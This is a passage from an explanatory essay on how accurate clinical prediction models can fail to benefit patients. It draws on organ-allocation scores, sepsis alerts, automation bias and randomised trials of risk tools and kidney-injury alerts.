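Model B has the higher AUC because it ranks more pairs of patients correctly, and AUC counts mistakes at the top and middle of the list equally. But if treatment works equally well for all ten patients, the clinic would prevent more complications with model A when it has fewer than ten places.

### One organ, one patient

When a donor heart becomes available, a transplant service must choose one patient to receive it. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) shows how badly an accurate model can perform at this task. The US sorts patients waiting for hearts into broad priority tiers, but is moving towards scores based on predictions. Health services in the US and elsewhere already use computed scores for lungs, livers and kidneys. Many such scores rely on survival models, which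 estimate how likely a patient is to be alive at each future time. A common type is Cox regression, in which each characteristic multiplies the patient's risk of death by a fixed factor.

Developers usually judge survival models by the C-index, which extends AUC to survival times. Among pairs of patients whose records show who survived longer, it is the share that the model ranks correctly.

Suppose 100 candidates need one heart and, for simple arithmetic, the first would live one year with it, the second two years, and so on up to 100. A model ranks candidates 2 to 100 perfectly but puts candidate 1 at the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the C-index is 0.98, far above the roughly 0.6 that the best heart-transplant models reach. Yet the heart goes to candidate 1, who would live one year with it, while choosing at random would give 50.5 years on average.

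Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, however close a model's C-index is to 1, no method of choosing one patient from its ranking can guarantee a better result than random selection. The proof uses a worst case in which the patient the method is most likely to choose is a poor candidate and all the others would benefit almost equally, so random selection is close to the best possible policy. When patients differ more, even a flawed ranking can be valuable. In the example with 100 candidates, a lottery among the model's top ten would give 86.5 years on average. The proof therefore does not show that current systems for allocating lungs, livers and kidneys do no better than random selection. The researchers tested their ideas only on heart data.

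They propose judging a model by how long its top-ranked patient actually survives, as a share of the longest survival in the group. This is a version of normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which researchers use to evaluate search engines. The flawed model above scores 1%. Unlike the C-index, this measure provides a guarantee, because a score of 50% means that giving the heart to the top-ranked patient achieves half the best possible survival.

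The researchers used American records of adult heart transplants since 1987 to train models for this purpose. Survival times are unknown for patients who are still alive, so the researchers first estimated those times with an ordinary survival model. They then trained a second model on the completed data, using a loss that combined squared error with a penalty for putting two patients in the wrong order. The penalty was larger for mistakes that lowered the ranking's NDCG more.

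The table shows the results for patients whose full survival time was known. The last column gives the same kind of score for the top 100 patients, with more weight on those ranked higher.

| Starting model | C-index, before and after retraining | Score for the top patient | Score for the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier (same prediction for everyone) | 0.500, 0.636 | 0.23, 0.44 | 0.27, 0.45 |
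| Cox regression | 0.623, 0.637 | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.631, 0.639 | 0.26, 0.40 | 0.39, 0.44 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 0.626, 0.637 | 0.27, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.44 |
| DeepHit (neural network) | 0.626, 0.637 | 0.22, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.44 |

Because the Kaplan–Meier method gives everyone the same prediction, its top choice is arbitrary. Before retraining, the other models' top choices were hardly better, and DeepHit's were slightly worse, although results that depend on a single patient vary widely. Retraining raised the score for the top patient by about half or more in every case. For the four models that distinguish between patients, the C-index rose by only about 0.01, so comparing C-indexes would have shown little of the improvement.

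The benefit for patients is much less certain. Zilberstein and colleagues estimate that their method could add nearly 50,000 years of life annually in the US. They multiply 4,000 transplants by 12 years, the typical time a transplanted heart lasts, which amounts to assuming that every heart would last twice as long. They did not simulate a year of allocation. A service with thousands of hearts needs thousands of recipients, so nearly all the hearts must go to patients ranked below the best candidate. Over the top 100 patients, retraining improved on Cox regression by only 4%.

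The gains were also less clear in the full registry, which includes patients who are still alive. With the more stable of two methods for handling their unknown survival times, retraining raised the estimated score for the top patient by 12% to 37%. That method uses survival models to fill in the missing times, so errors in those models could distort the result.

### The British liver score

Zilberstein and colleagues predict only survival after a transplant, because most people on the waiting list for a heart would die soon without one. A liver service also has to consider how long each patient can wait. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme that covers about half of donated livers. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service considered giving priority to the sickest patients or to those who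 would live longest after a transplant, but chose to prioritize those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two models behind the scheme. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between the two predictions, and for most adults the service offers each liver to the patient with the highest score for that liver. Before 2018, livers went to regional centres, which chose patients by need.

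The developers had little data on longer survival, so the score counts only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, but about as likely to survive five years with one, so their five-year gain from a transplant is smaller.

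| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Expected survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Lifetime gain | 32 years | 11 years |
| Expected survival within the next five years, without and with a transplant | 2.5 and 4.5 years | 0.9 and 4.4 years |
| Gain within five years | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years of life. Better predictions of five-year survival would not change this, because the predictions in the example are already correct. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients are expected to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The score therefore mostly measures how soon patients would die without one, even though its developers meant it to also account for survival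 after the transplant.

A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. In 2023, a liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Patients who can safely wait often should, so a longer wait is not necessarily a mistake. The specialist's claim is more serious because it concerns young patients who are very ill.

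In the first three years of the UK's liver allocation scheme, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted that patients with cancer would live longer than otherwise similar patients without it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score's output and lack of transparency in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023).

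Transplant doctors defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

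NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that in the years since the scheme began, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival a year after a transplant did not change significantly. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with national allocation, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the score. They also don't count the years of life that younger patients may have lost.

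The service re-estimated the score in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias against patients with cancer. In May 2023, it removed inpatient status from the models for patients without cancer. The five-year limit remained. The service later opened a formal review of the scheme, and PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for an independent review of the score and a clear explanation of how much each factor counts. Late in 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant reported that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

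### When staff cannot check everyone

A limit on staff time works differently from a limit on organs, because clinicians don't always follow the ranking. They may overlook a patient whom the model flags, or check one whom it doesn't. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects the choice of cut-off and model.

In one example, a service can see 20 of 100 people. Anyone may ask to be seen, and the service takes requests in random order. A flagged person has a 60% chance of asking, and anyone else has a 10% chance. People's chances of needing care are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the model ranks people perfectly by that chance. The last column of the table is calculated from these assumptions.

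| People flagged | Requests from flagged people | Requests from others | People in need whom the service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 18 | 7 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 24 | 6 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10 people leaves five places empty. Flagging 20 fills every place, but flagging 30 is slightly better because more of the places go to flagged people, who are more likely to need care. Flagging 40 brings in too many people with less need. Chan and colleagues prove that the service should flag either the number of people needed to fill its places or the number that makes the average request most valuable, whichever is larger.

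So even a service with very few places should flag a certain minimum number of people, unless nobody asks to be seen without being flagged. A model's AUC also depends on how well it does at stricter cut-offs, which the service should never use. So when two models' ROC curves cross, the one with the higher AUC can be the worse choice here too. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of mean squared error, a common measure for continuous outcomes, but they work through the argument only for AUC.

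The researchers tested this with records of 85,160 hospital stays in New York, comparing two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A commercial model from Epic, a supplier of electronic records, had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had an AUC of 0.806. In their simulation, a physician assistant was responsible for 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them in a shift. When the assistant could check no more than 30, the model with the lower AUC led to timely checks for 13.1% more sepsis patients on average, and up to 22.8% more.

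A badly chosen cut-off could reduce timely checks by even more. Fixed cut-offs that ignored the assistant's capacity led to as many as 40% fewer than the best cut-off for the same model. These results depend on a clinician's estimate that the assistant would check 60% of flagged patients and 10% of others if time allowed. They also assume that the assistant takes requests in random order. The simulation did not measure whether the extra checks would save lives.

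### When the prediction arrives

An accurate prediction can also come too late. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) examined 19,331 surgical admissions to a Los Angeles hospital. In 969 cases (5.0%), the patient was readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days. The researchers simulated a clinician who could see eight patients a day and always chose those with the highest predicted risk of readmission.

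Two of the four models compared are established scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. Both use the length of the hospital stay, so they are available only on the day a patient goes home. The other two models, one of which uses laboratory results, are available from the day of surgery. The table shows how many of the patients seen by the clinician later returned to hospital.

| Model | AUC | Available from | Clinic on Mondays | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
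|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | Day of discharge | 86 | 173 | 437 |
| LACE | 0.737 | Day of discharge | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| New model without laboratory results | 0.728 | Day of surgery | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| New model with laboratory results | 0.854 | Day of surgery | 258 | 423 | 672 |

The new model without laboratory results had a slightly lower AUC than LACE, but it found 70% more of these patients when the clinic ran only on Mondays. A clinician using LACE could choose only among patients going home that day, so would never see someone who left on a Tuesday. The gap narrowed to 10% when the clinic ran from Monday to Friday.

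The difference in AUC between these two models is small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison mainly shows how much timing matters when accuracy is about equal. Net benefit doesn't reflect the effect of timing either. At a 10% threshold, it was 0.0050 for LACE and 0.0053 for the new model. Greater accuracy did help when two models were available at the same time. With a Monday clinic, the more accurate model found 258 patients and the other found 155.

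Mišić and colleagues assumed that seeing the clinician would prevent 10% of readmissions, whoever the patient was. The Monday clinic would then prevent about 16 readmissions if it chose patients using the version of the new model without laboratory results, and nine if it used LACE. No such clinic existed at the hospital. Diao, Wedlund and Kvedar (2021), in *Beyond performance metrics*, add that one clinician for a 520-bed hospital may be an unrealistically tight limit, and that real programmes often continue after patients go home.

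### A better model or more places?

In the readmission simulation, switching to a more accurate model helped almost as much as adding clinic time. With the less accurate of the two new models, a second clinic day each week raised the number of patients found from 155 to 263. Keeping one day but switching to the more accurate model raised it to 258. The second day cost an extra $72,600 over the 28 months of the simulation, though it also saved slightly more through prevented readmissions. After allowing for that difference, the more accurate model would be the cheaper option if it cost less than about $68,000 more to set up and run than the less accurate one.

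Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, analyses this choice in general terms. He defines

**prediction-access ratio = gain from slightly more places / gain from slightly better predictions.**

In his simplest model, people's benefits from treatment follow a normal distribution, and a service treats those with the highest predicted benefit. The ratio is then r/α, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit and α is the share of people the service can treat.

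Suppose a model explains 4% of the variation in benefit, so r is 0.2, and the service can treat 2% of people, so α is 0.02. The ratio r/α is then 10, which means that a small increase in the share treated does about ten times as much good as an equally large increase in the correlation. Widening access is better value unless it costs more than ten times as much. Before costs, by this formula, improving predictions does more good only when r is smaller than α, for example when a weak model is used in a service with plenty of places.

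*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers a service that wants to find as many of the people in greatest need as possible. If 20% of people are in need and the service can screen only 10%, even a perfect model can reach no more than half of those in need. The paper finds that a small increase in screening usually does more good than an equally small increase in how much of the variation in need the model explains. Better prediction does more good when the current model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the service has just enough places for everyone in need.

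They checked this with records of German jobseekers, about 15% of whom stayed unemployed for more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work. To reach three-quarters of those at highest risk, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. With a much simpler model, a four-level decision tree, the office would reach only 1% to 8% fewer of the highest-risk people, and it could make up the difference by screening more jobseekers.

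These results support spending on staff before small improvements to a model, but they don't apply to every medical decision. Perdomo assumes that treatment helps most of the people who might receive it, and excludes invasive tests that could harm many of them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who isn't in need does no harm. Both also assume that a service can pay for more places, for example by hiring another clinician. A transplant service can't buy more livers, so it has more reason to invest in choosing the right patient for each one.

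## What clinicians do with a more accurate prediction

A prediction helps a patient only if it gives clinicians new information, they notice it and act on it, and the treatment works. A more accurate model can lose its advantage at any of these steps.

Suppose 100 hospital patients will develop a complication, and doctors would recognise the danger in 70 of them without any model. An old model flags 70 of the 100, including 25 of the 30 whom doctors would have missed. A new model flags 90, with no more false alarms than the old one, but only 20 of those 30. Suppose doctors act on half of the alerts about patients they would have missed, and treatment prevents the complication in 40% of the patients treated. The old model then prevents 25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5 complications and the new one prevents 4. The new model's sensitivity is 20 percentage points higher, but it improved only among patients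 whom doctors would have recognised anyway.

### Predicting what doctors already know

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18% of all inpatients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which only 12% of the admitted patients flagged by the model had sepsis. These figures imply that among 1,000 inpatients, about 180 would set off an alert and about 22 of those would have sepsis, while about 44 others would have sepsis without an alert.

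Even when the model correctly identified sepsis, its warning was not always useful. The first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, which could raise the patient's score, so the model may have been partly detecting the doctor's suspicion.

The usual research definition of sepsis makes this hard to notice. It requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A score can therefore rise after a doctor has started to investigate but before the recorded onset of sepsis, and researchers validating the score will count that rise as an early warning. Kamran and colleagues tested the first version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Its AUC was 0.62 when they included all predictions made before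 the recorded onset, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they included only those made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They assumed that clinicians had recognised sepsis when they first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis).

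| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before recorded onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before recognition, for cases flagged | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

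AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors recognized sepsis, so the second version does much more than flag cases doctors already suspect. It also did better than the first version at every site. The evaluation left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. In Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases.

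Doctors in this study could see the second version's alerts but not the first's. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which would have made the second version look more accurate than it was. But the overall rate of sepsis was similar to that of earlier years, so this effect was probably small.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without showing clinicians its predictions. Its AUC was 0.86 when they scored each of 31,951 hospital stays once, but 0.62 when they scored its predictions hour by hour.

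To score each stay once, the researchers took a patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay if sepsis never developed. A doctor cannot choose scores this way without knowing whether sepsis will follow. For the hourly analysis, the researchers took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they scored each stay once.

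Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got much higher AUCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model to local patients, unlike the Boston hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. Giving new arrivals higher scores than patients who had been in hospital for days therefore did not raise the average, although 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission.

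Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, so doctors don't have to keep dismissing the same warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms muted later warnings for patients who were about to develop sepsis. The model's scores were the same with and without muting, so a hospital's alert settings alone could remove most of their value.

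None of these validations measured whether the alerts helped patients. Liu and colleagues cite a before-and-after comparison of a different sepsis system that found lower mortality. Such systems may therefore save lives, but other improvements in care over the same period could also explain the result.

### When errors fall where clinicians trust the model

Doctors who work with a model for long enough learn when to rely on it. An update can make the model more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where they have stopped checking its answers. Suppose a doctor has learned to accept the model's answer in her 800 routine cases and to ignore it in her 200 complicated ones, where she is right 85% of the time on her own.

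| Correct decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, routine cases | 784 (98%) | 752 (94%) |
| Model, complicated cases | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| Model alone, all cases | 884 (88.4%) | 912 (91.2%) |
| Doctor and model together | 784 + 170 = 954 | 752 + 170 = 922 |

The new model makes 28 more correct predictions than the old one, but the doctor makes 32 fewer correct decisions with it. The new model is more accurate in complicated cases, where she is still better than it is, but it makes new errors in routine cases, where she trusts it. If she noticed the change and went back to judging routine cases herself, getting 96% of them right, she would make 938 correct decisions in total, still fewer than with the old model.

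Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update could make a model more accurate and still make its users perform worse, because the model's new errors conflicted with what users had learned about when to trust it. They proposed retraining models with an extra penalty for errors that the previous version did not make.

Automation bias means relying too much on a computer's wrong advice. One proposed remedy is for the system to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the doctor. Simulations of this approach usually assume that doctors then decide as they would have without any system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

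The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. For each patient, they decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw every prediction. For the other half, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the system hid, or would have hidden, its prediction.

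| | No AI | Predictions shown, about 89% of them wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment, did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Did not need treatment, got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the unnecessary treatments, but for every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians still missed 11 more than they had without AI. Every prediction still on the screen was correct. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or that the displayed conditions may have come to mind more easily. This happened even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a missing prediction meant the system was giving no opinion.

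Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. However, the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. The net effect on patients is also unclear, because the correct predictions shown may have improved decisions about the other conditions. The researchers also knew the right diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. A hospital's system would have to select predictions without that information, so it would probably still show some wrong ones.

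### When better accuracy leads to too much use

Greater accuracy can also lead doctors to use a tool more often than is good for their patients. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, show how this could happen with a mathematical model. A doctor has to choose between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. Without AI, the doctor chooses correctly with probability m. With AI, the probability is ρ, the accuracy of the tool. Let b be the benefit of the right treatment and c the cost to the patient of using the tool, such as a fee or discomfort with it. Using the tool is good for the patient when

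**(ρ − m) · b > c.**

The doctor may also gain from each use, for instance through a payment from an insurer. If the doctor gives this gain a weight of g, he or she will use the tool when

**(ρ − m) · b > c − g.**

The doctor therefore uses it for some patients who would be better off without it. In the table, b is 100, c is 10, g is 6, and m is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. These values are invented.

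| Accuracy of the tool | Share of patients for whom the doctor uses it | Average effect on those patients | Average effect over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0% | – | 0 |
| 60% | 12% | −3 | −0.4 |
| 66% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 52% | +7 | +3.6 |

Raising accuracy from 54% to 60% makes patients worse off because the doctor starts using a tool that is not yet good enough to justify its cost. Further improvements help, since the benefit to patients for whom the doctor already uses the tool soon outweighs the harm from extra use. In this simple version, more accuracy harms patients only while doctors use the tool for a small share of them, here less than 12%. If doctors gained nothing from each use, more accuracy would never harm patients.

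Luan and colleagues focus on a 2024 American rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms. In their model, doctors risk a penalty if they follow wrong advice from a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group, so they use the tool less often for that group. If regulators required equal accuracy, the tool would become more accurate for the disadvantaged group and the penalty would no longer apply. Doctors would then use it more, sometimes so much that the disadvantaged group would end up worse off. The requirement could also harm the other group, because the developer would meet it partly by making the tool less accurate for that group.

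The analysis includes no data on real doctors. It assumes they know how accurate the tool is for each group and implies they always follow its advice once they ask for it. In the trials below, doctors often ignored or rejected advice they had not asked for, so underuse of advice may be the more common problem.

### A trial of blood-clot prediction in children

The randomised trials described here compared using a tool with not using it, rather than a more accurate model with a less accurate one. They therefore show how accurate information can fail to help patients, but not that an increase in accuracy hurt anyone. Hospitals that replaced Epic's first sepsis model with its second did switch to a more accurate one, but Wong and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions, not patients' outcomes.

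*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a blood clot prediction model at a children's hospital in Nashville. A computer randomly assigned each hospital stay to the intervention or to usual care and updated every patient's risk daily. In the intervention group, a haematologist reviewed the records of patients whose risk reached 2.5%. If a preventive blood thinner seemed appropriate, the haematologist recommended it to the patient's doctors in person or by phone.

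The model was accurate. In the usual-care group, its C-statistic was 0.80, and it flagged 86% of the patients who developed clots and 10% of those who did not. Across both groups, it flagged 121 of the 135 patients with clots. But the intervention group had more clots than the usual-care group, with 77 in 8,717 stays (0.9%) compared with 58 in 8,710 (0.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.10), but there was no sign of a benefit.

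| Intervention group | Hospital stays | Stays with a clot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,717 | 77 |
| Model put the risk at 2.5% or more | 974 | 71 |
| Haematologist recommended a blood thinner | 287 | 16 |
| Doctors started it on that advice | 74 | 7 |

Walker and colleagues think the main reason for the failure was that doctors followed only 26% of the recommendations. Some doctors were worried about bleeding. Others expected the patient to go home soon, or expected to remove the patient's central line, a common source of clots, within a day. Three of the 74 treated patients had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding.

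Better compliance would probably not have been enough, because only nine of the 77 clots occurred in patients whose doctors had rejected the advice. Even if treatment had prevented all nine, the intervention group would have had 68 clots, still more than the usual-care group. The haematologists made no recommendation for most flagged patients who developed clots. They worked only on weekdays and reviewed about half of the flagged stays. They judged 203 of the 490 patients they reviewed unsuitable for the drug, for example because of kidney problems or upcoming surgery. F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, wrote in The Hospitalist that missed weekends might explain about 40% of the cases without a recommendation.

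The treatment may also have been too weak. Walker and colleagues cite newer evidence that higher doses may work better in some children. They also suggest that doctors responded to the warnings in other ways, such as removing central lines sooner. That could explain why patients whose doctors refused the drug did no worse than the others. It would not explain why the intervention group as a whole did no better than the usual-care group, since removing lines sooner should have reduced clots.

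### A Welsh tool that was followed by more admissions

In Wales, a tool meant to reduce hospital admissions may have increased them. PRISM uses 37 facts about a patient to predict the risk of an emergency admission in the next year. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues introduced it at 32 general practices with 230,099 patients (*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, 2018). All the practices began without it and received it in a random order, so the researchers could compare practices that had it with those still waiting, and allow for changes over time.

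PRISM's C-statistic was 0.749, comparable to that of similar tools, although it underestimated the risk for high-risk patients. After practices received it, emergency admissions rose by 1%, visits to emergency departments by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Death rates did not differ. Patients reported better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction, and their overall quality of life did not change. Snooks and colleagues suggest that PRISM, together with payments for reviewing high-risk patients, made doctors aware of unmet needs and more willing to send people to hospital.

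Some of the extra admissions may have been good for the patients, if they needed that care. NIHR Evidence's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions* suggests that local services may have been unable to manage complex illness outside hospital. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams but never did, so a doctor who learned that a patient was at high risk had few new ways to help.

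There are reasons to doubt that PRISM caused the whole increase. Staff logged in only 260 times, about eight times per practice, though most practices also printed lists of patients. The estimated extra cost was £76 per patient per year, or about £17 million a year for everyone in the trial, which is a lot to attribute to so little use. The reported rise in admissions was largest among the patients at highest risk, but this result depends on log-transforming the admission counts, which gives less weight to people with many admissions. In the untransformed figures, adjusted admissions fell slightly in the two highest-risk groups.

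### Alerts for kidney injury

An alert can also fail when it is almost certainly correct. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up for patients whose kidney function had suddenly declined. The alert applies a standard rule to blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, so it detects an injury that has already happened rather than predicting one. Doctors often miss these injuries because they cause no symptoms.

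The trial randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to alerts or usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Doctors did notice the alerts, recording the injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the usual-care group. They also ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often for the alert group.

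The number of deaths was about the same overall, but not at each type of hospital. The table's figures for teaching hospitals are the totals minus the figures for non-teaching hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six hospitals | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

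Wilson and colleagues take the difference at the non-teaching hospitals seriously, but describe it as a hypothesis for further research. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison (P = 0.003). The death rate there under usual care also matched the rate from two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate among usual-care patients doesn't explain it. But the researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals, and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Adjusting for patients' characteristics also reduced the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82% to 58%.

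The researchers could not explain how the alerts might have caused deaths. Extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not account for them. The researchers suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important problems or led them to do something unnecessary, and that larger hospitals may have had better safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses.

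Other studies of kidney alerts have found mixed results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with fewer patients whose kidney injury worsened and more who had dialysis. The results seem to depend on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials had less favourable results.

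Alerts may work better when they point to a specific action. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that the trial had more than 5,000 patients and that doctors who received the alerts stopped the drugs significantly more often. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an improvement across the whole trial.

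## Testing whether a model helps patients, and what regulators require

To measure how a model affects patients' welfare, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes when doctors use the model with what those outcomes would have been without it. Old records usually show only outcomes without the model, because doctors weren't using it then.

### What past records can show

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out what such records can still reveal about a model that triggers an alert. Suppose it would have flagged 100 patients who went on to have a bad outcome. These true positives are the most outcomes the alert could have prevented, since treatment won't save everyone and an alert does nothing for patients it misses. If treatment after an alert multiplies everyone's risk by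 the same factor, ρ, then

**outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives.**

If treatment prevents the outcome in half of true positives (ρ = 0.5), a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 outcomes and one with 80 prevents 40. The first model prevents more outcomes for any helpful treatment, so researchers can rank the two without knowing ρ. They can also count how many alerts each model would have produced.

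The ranking can fail when treatment helps some patients more than others, as in the hospital with groups A and B. The upper limit covers only benefits, not the harm from unnecessary treatment. It also holds only if the treatment is absent from the records, which is false when a model leads doctors to withdraw existing care, as in the pneumonia example.

Models that make repeated predictions are harder to assess. Schuler and colleagues describe the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates every hour a hospital patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours and sends an alert if the risk is above 5%. Once staff act on an alert, the patient's later test results may differ from those in records from before the system was used. Ten hourly predictions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of alerts and non-alerts, and the records cover only the sequence with no alerts.

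Schuler and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of scoring every hour as a separate success or failure. They also reject choosing which predictions to score based on when the outcome occurred, since nobody knows that in advance. Counting only each patient's first alert is more useful because it gives an upper limit on preventable outcomes, and the correct number of alerts if staff ignore later ones.

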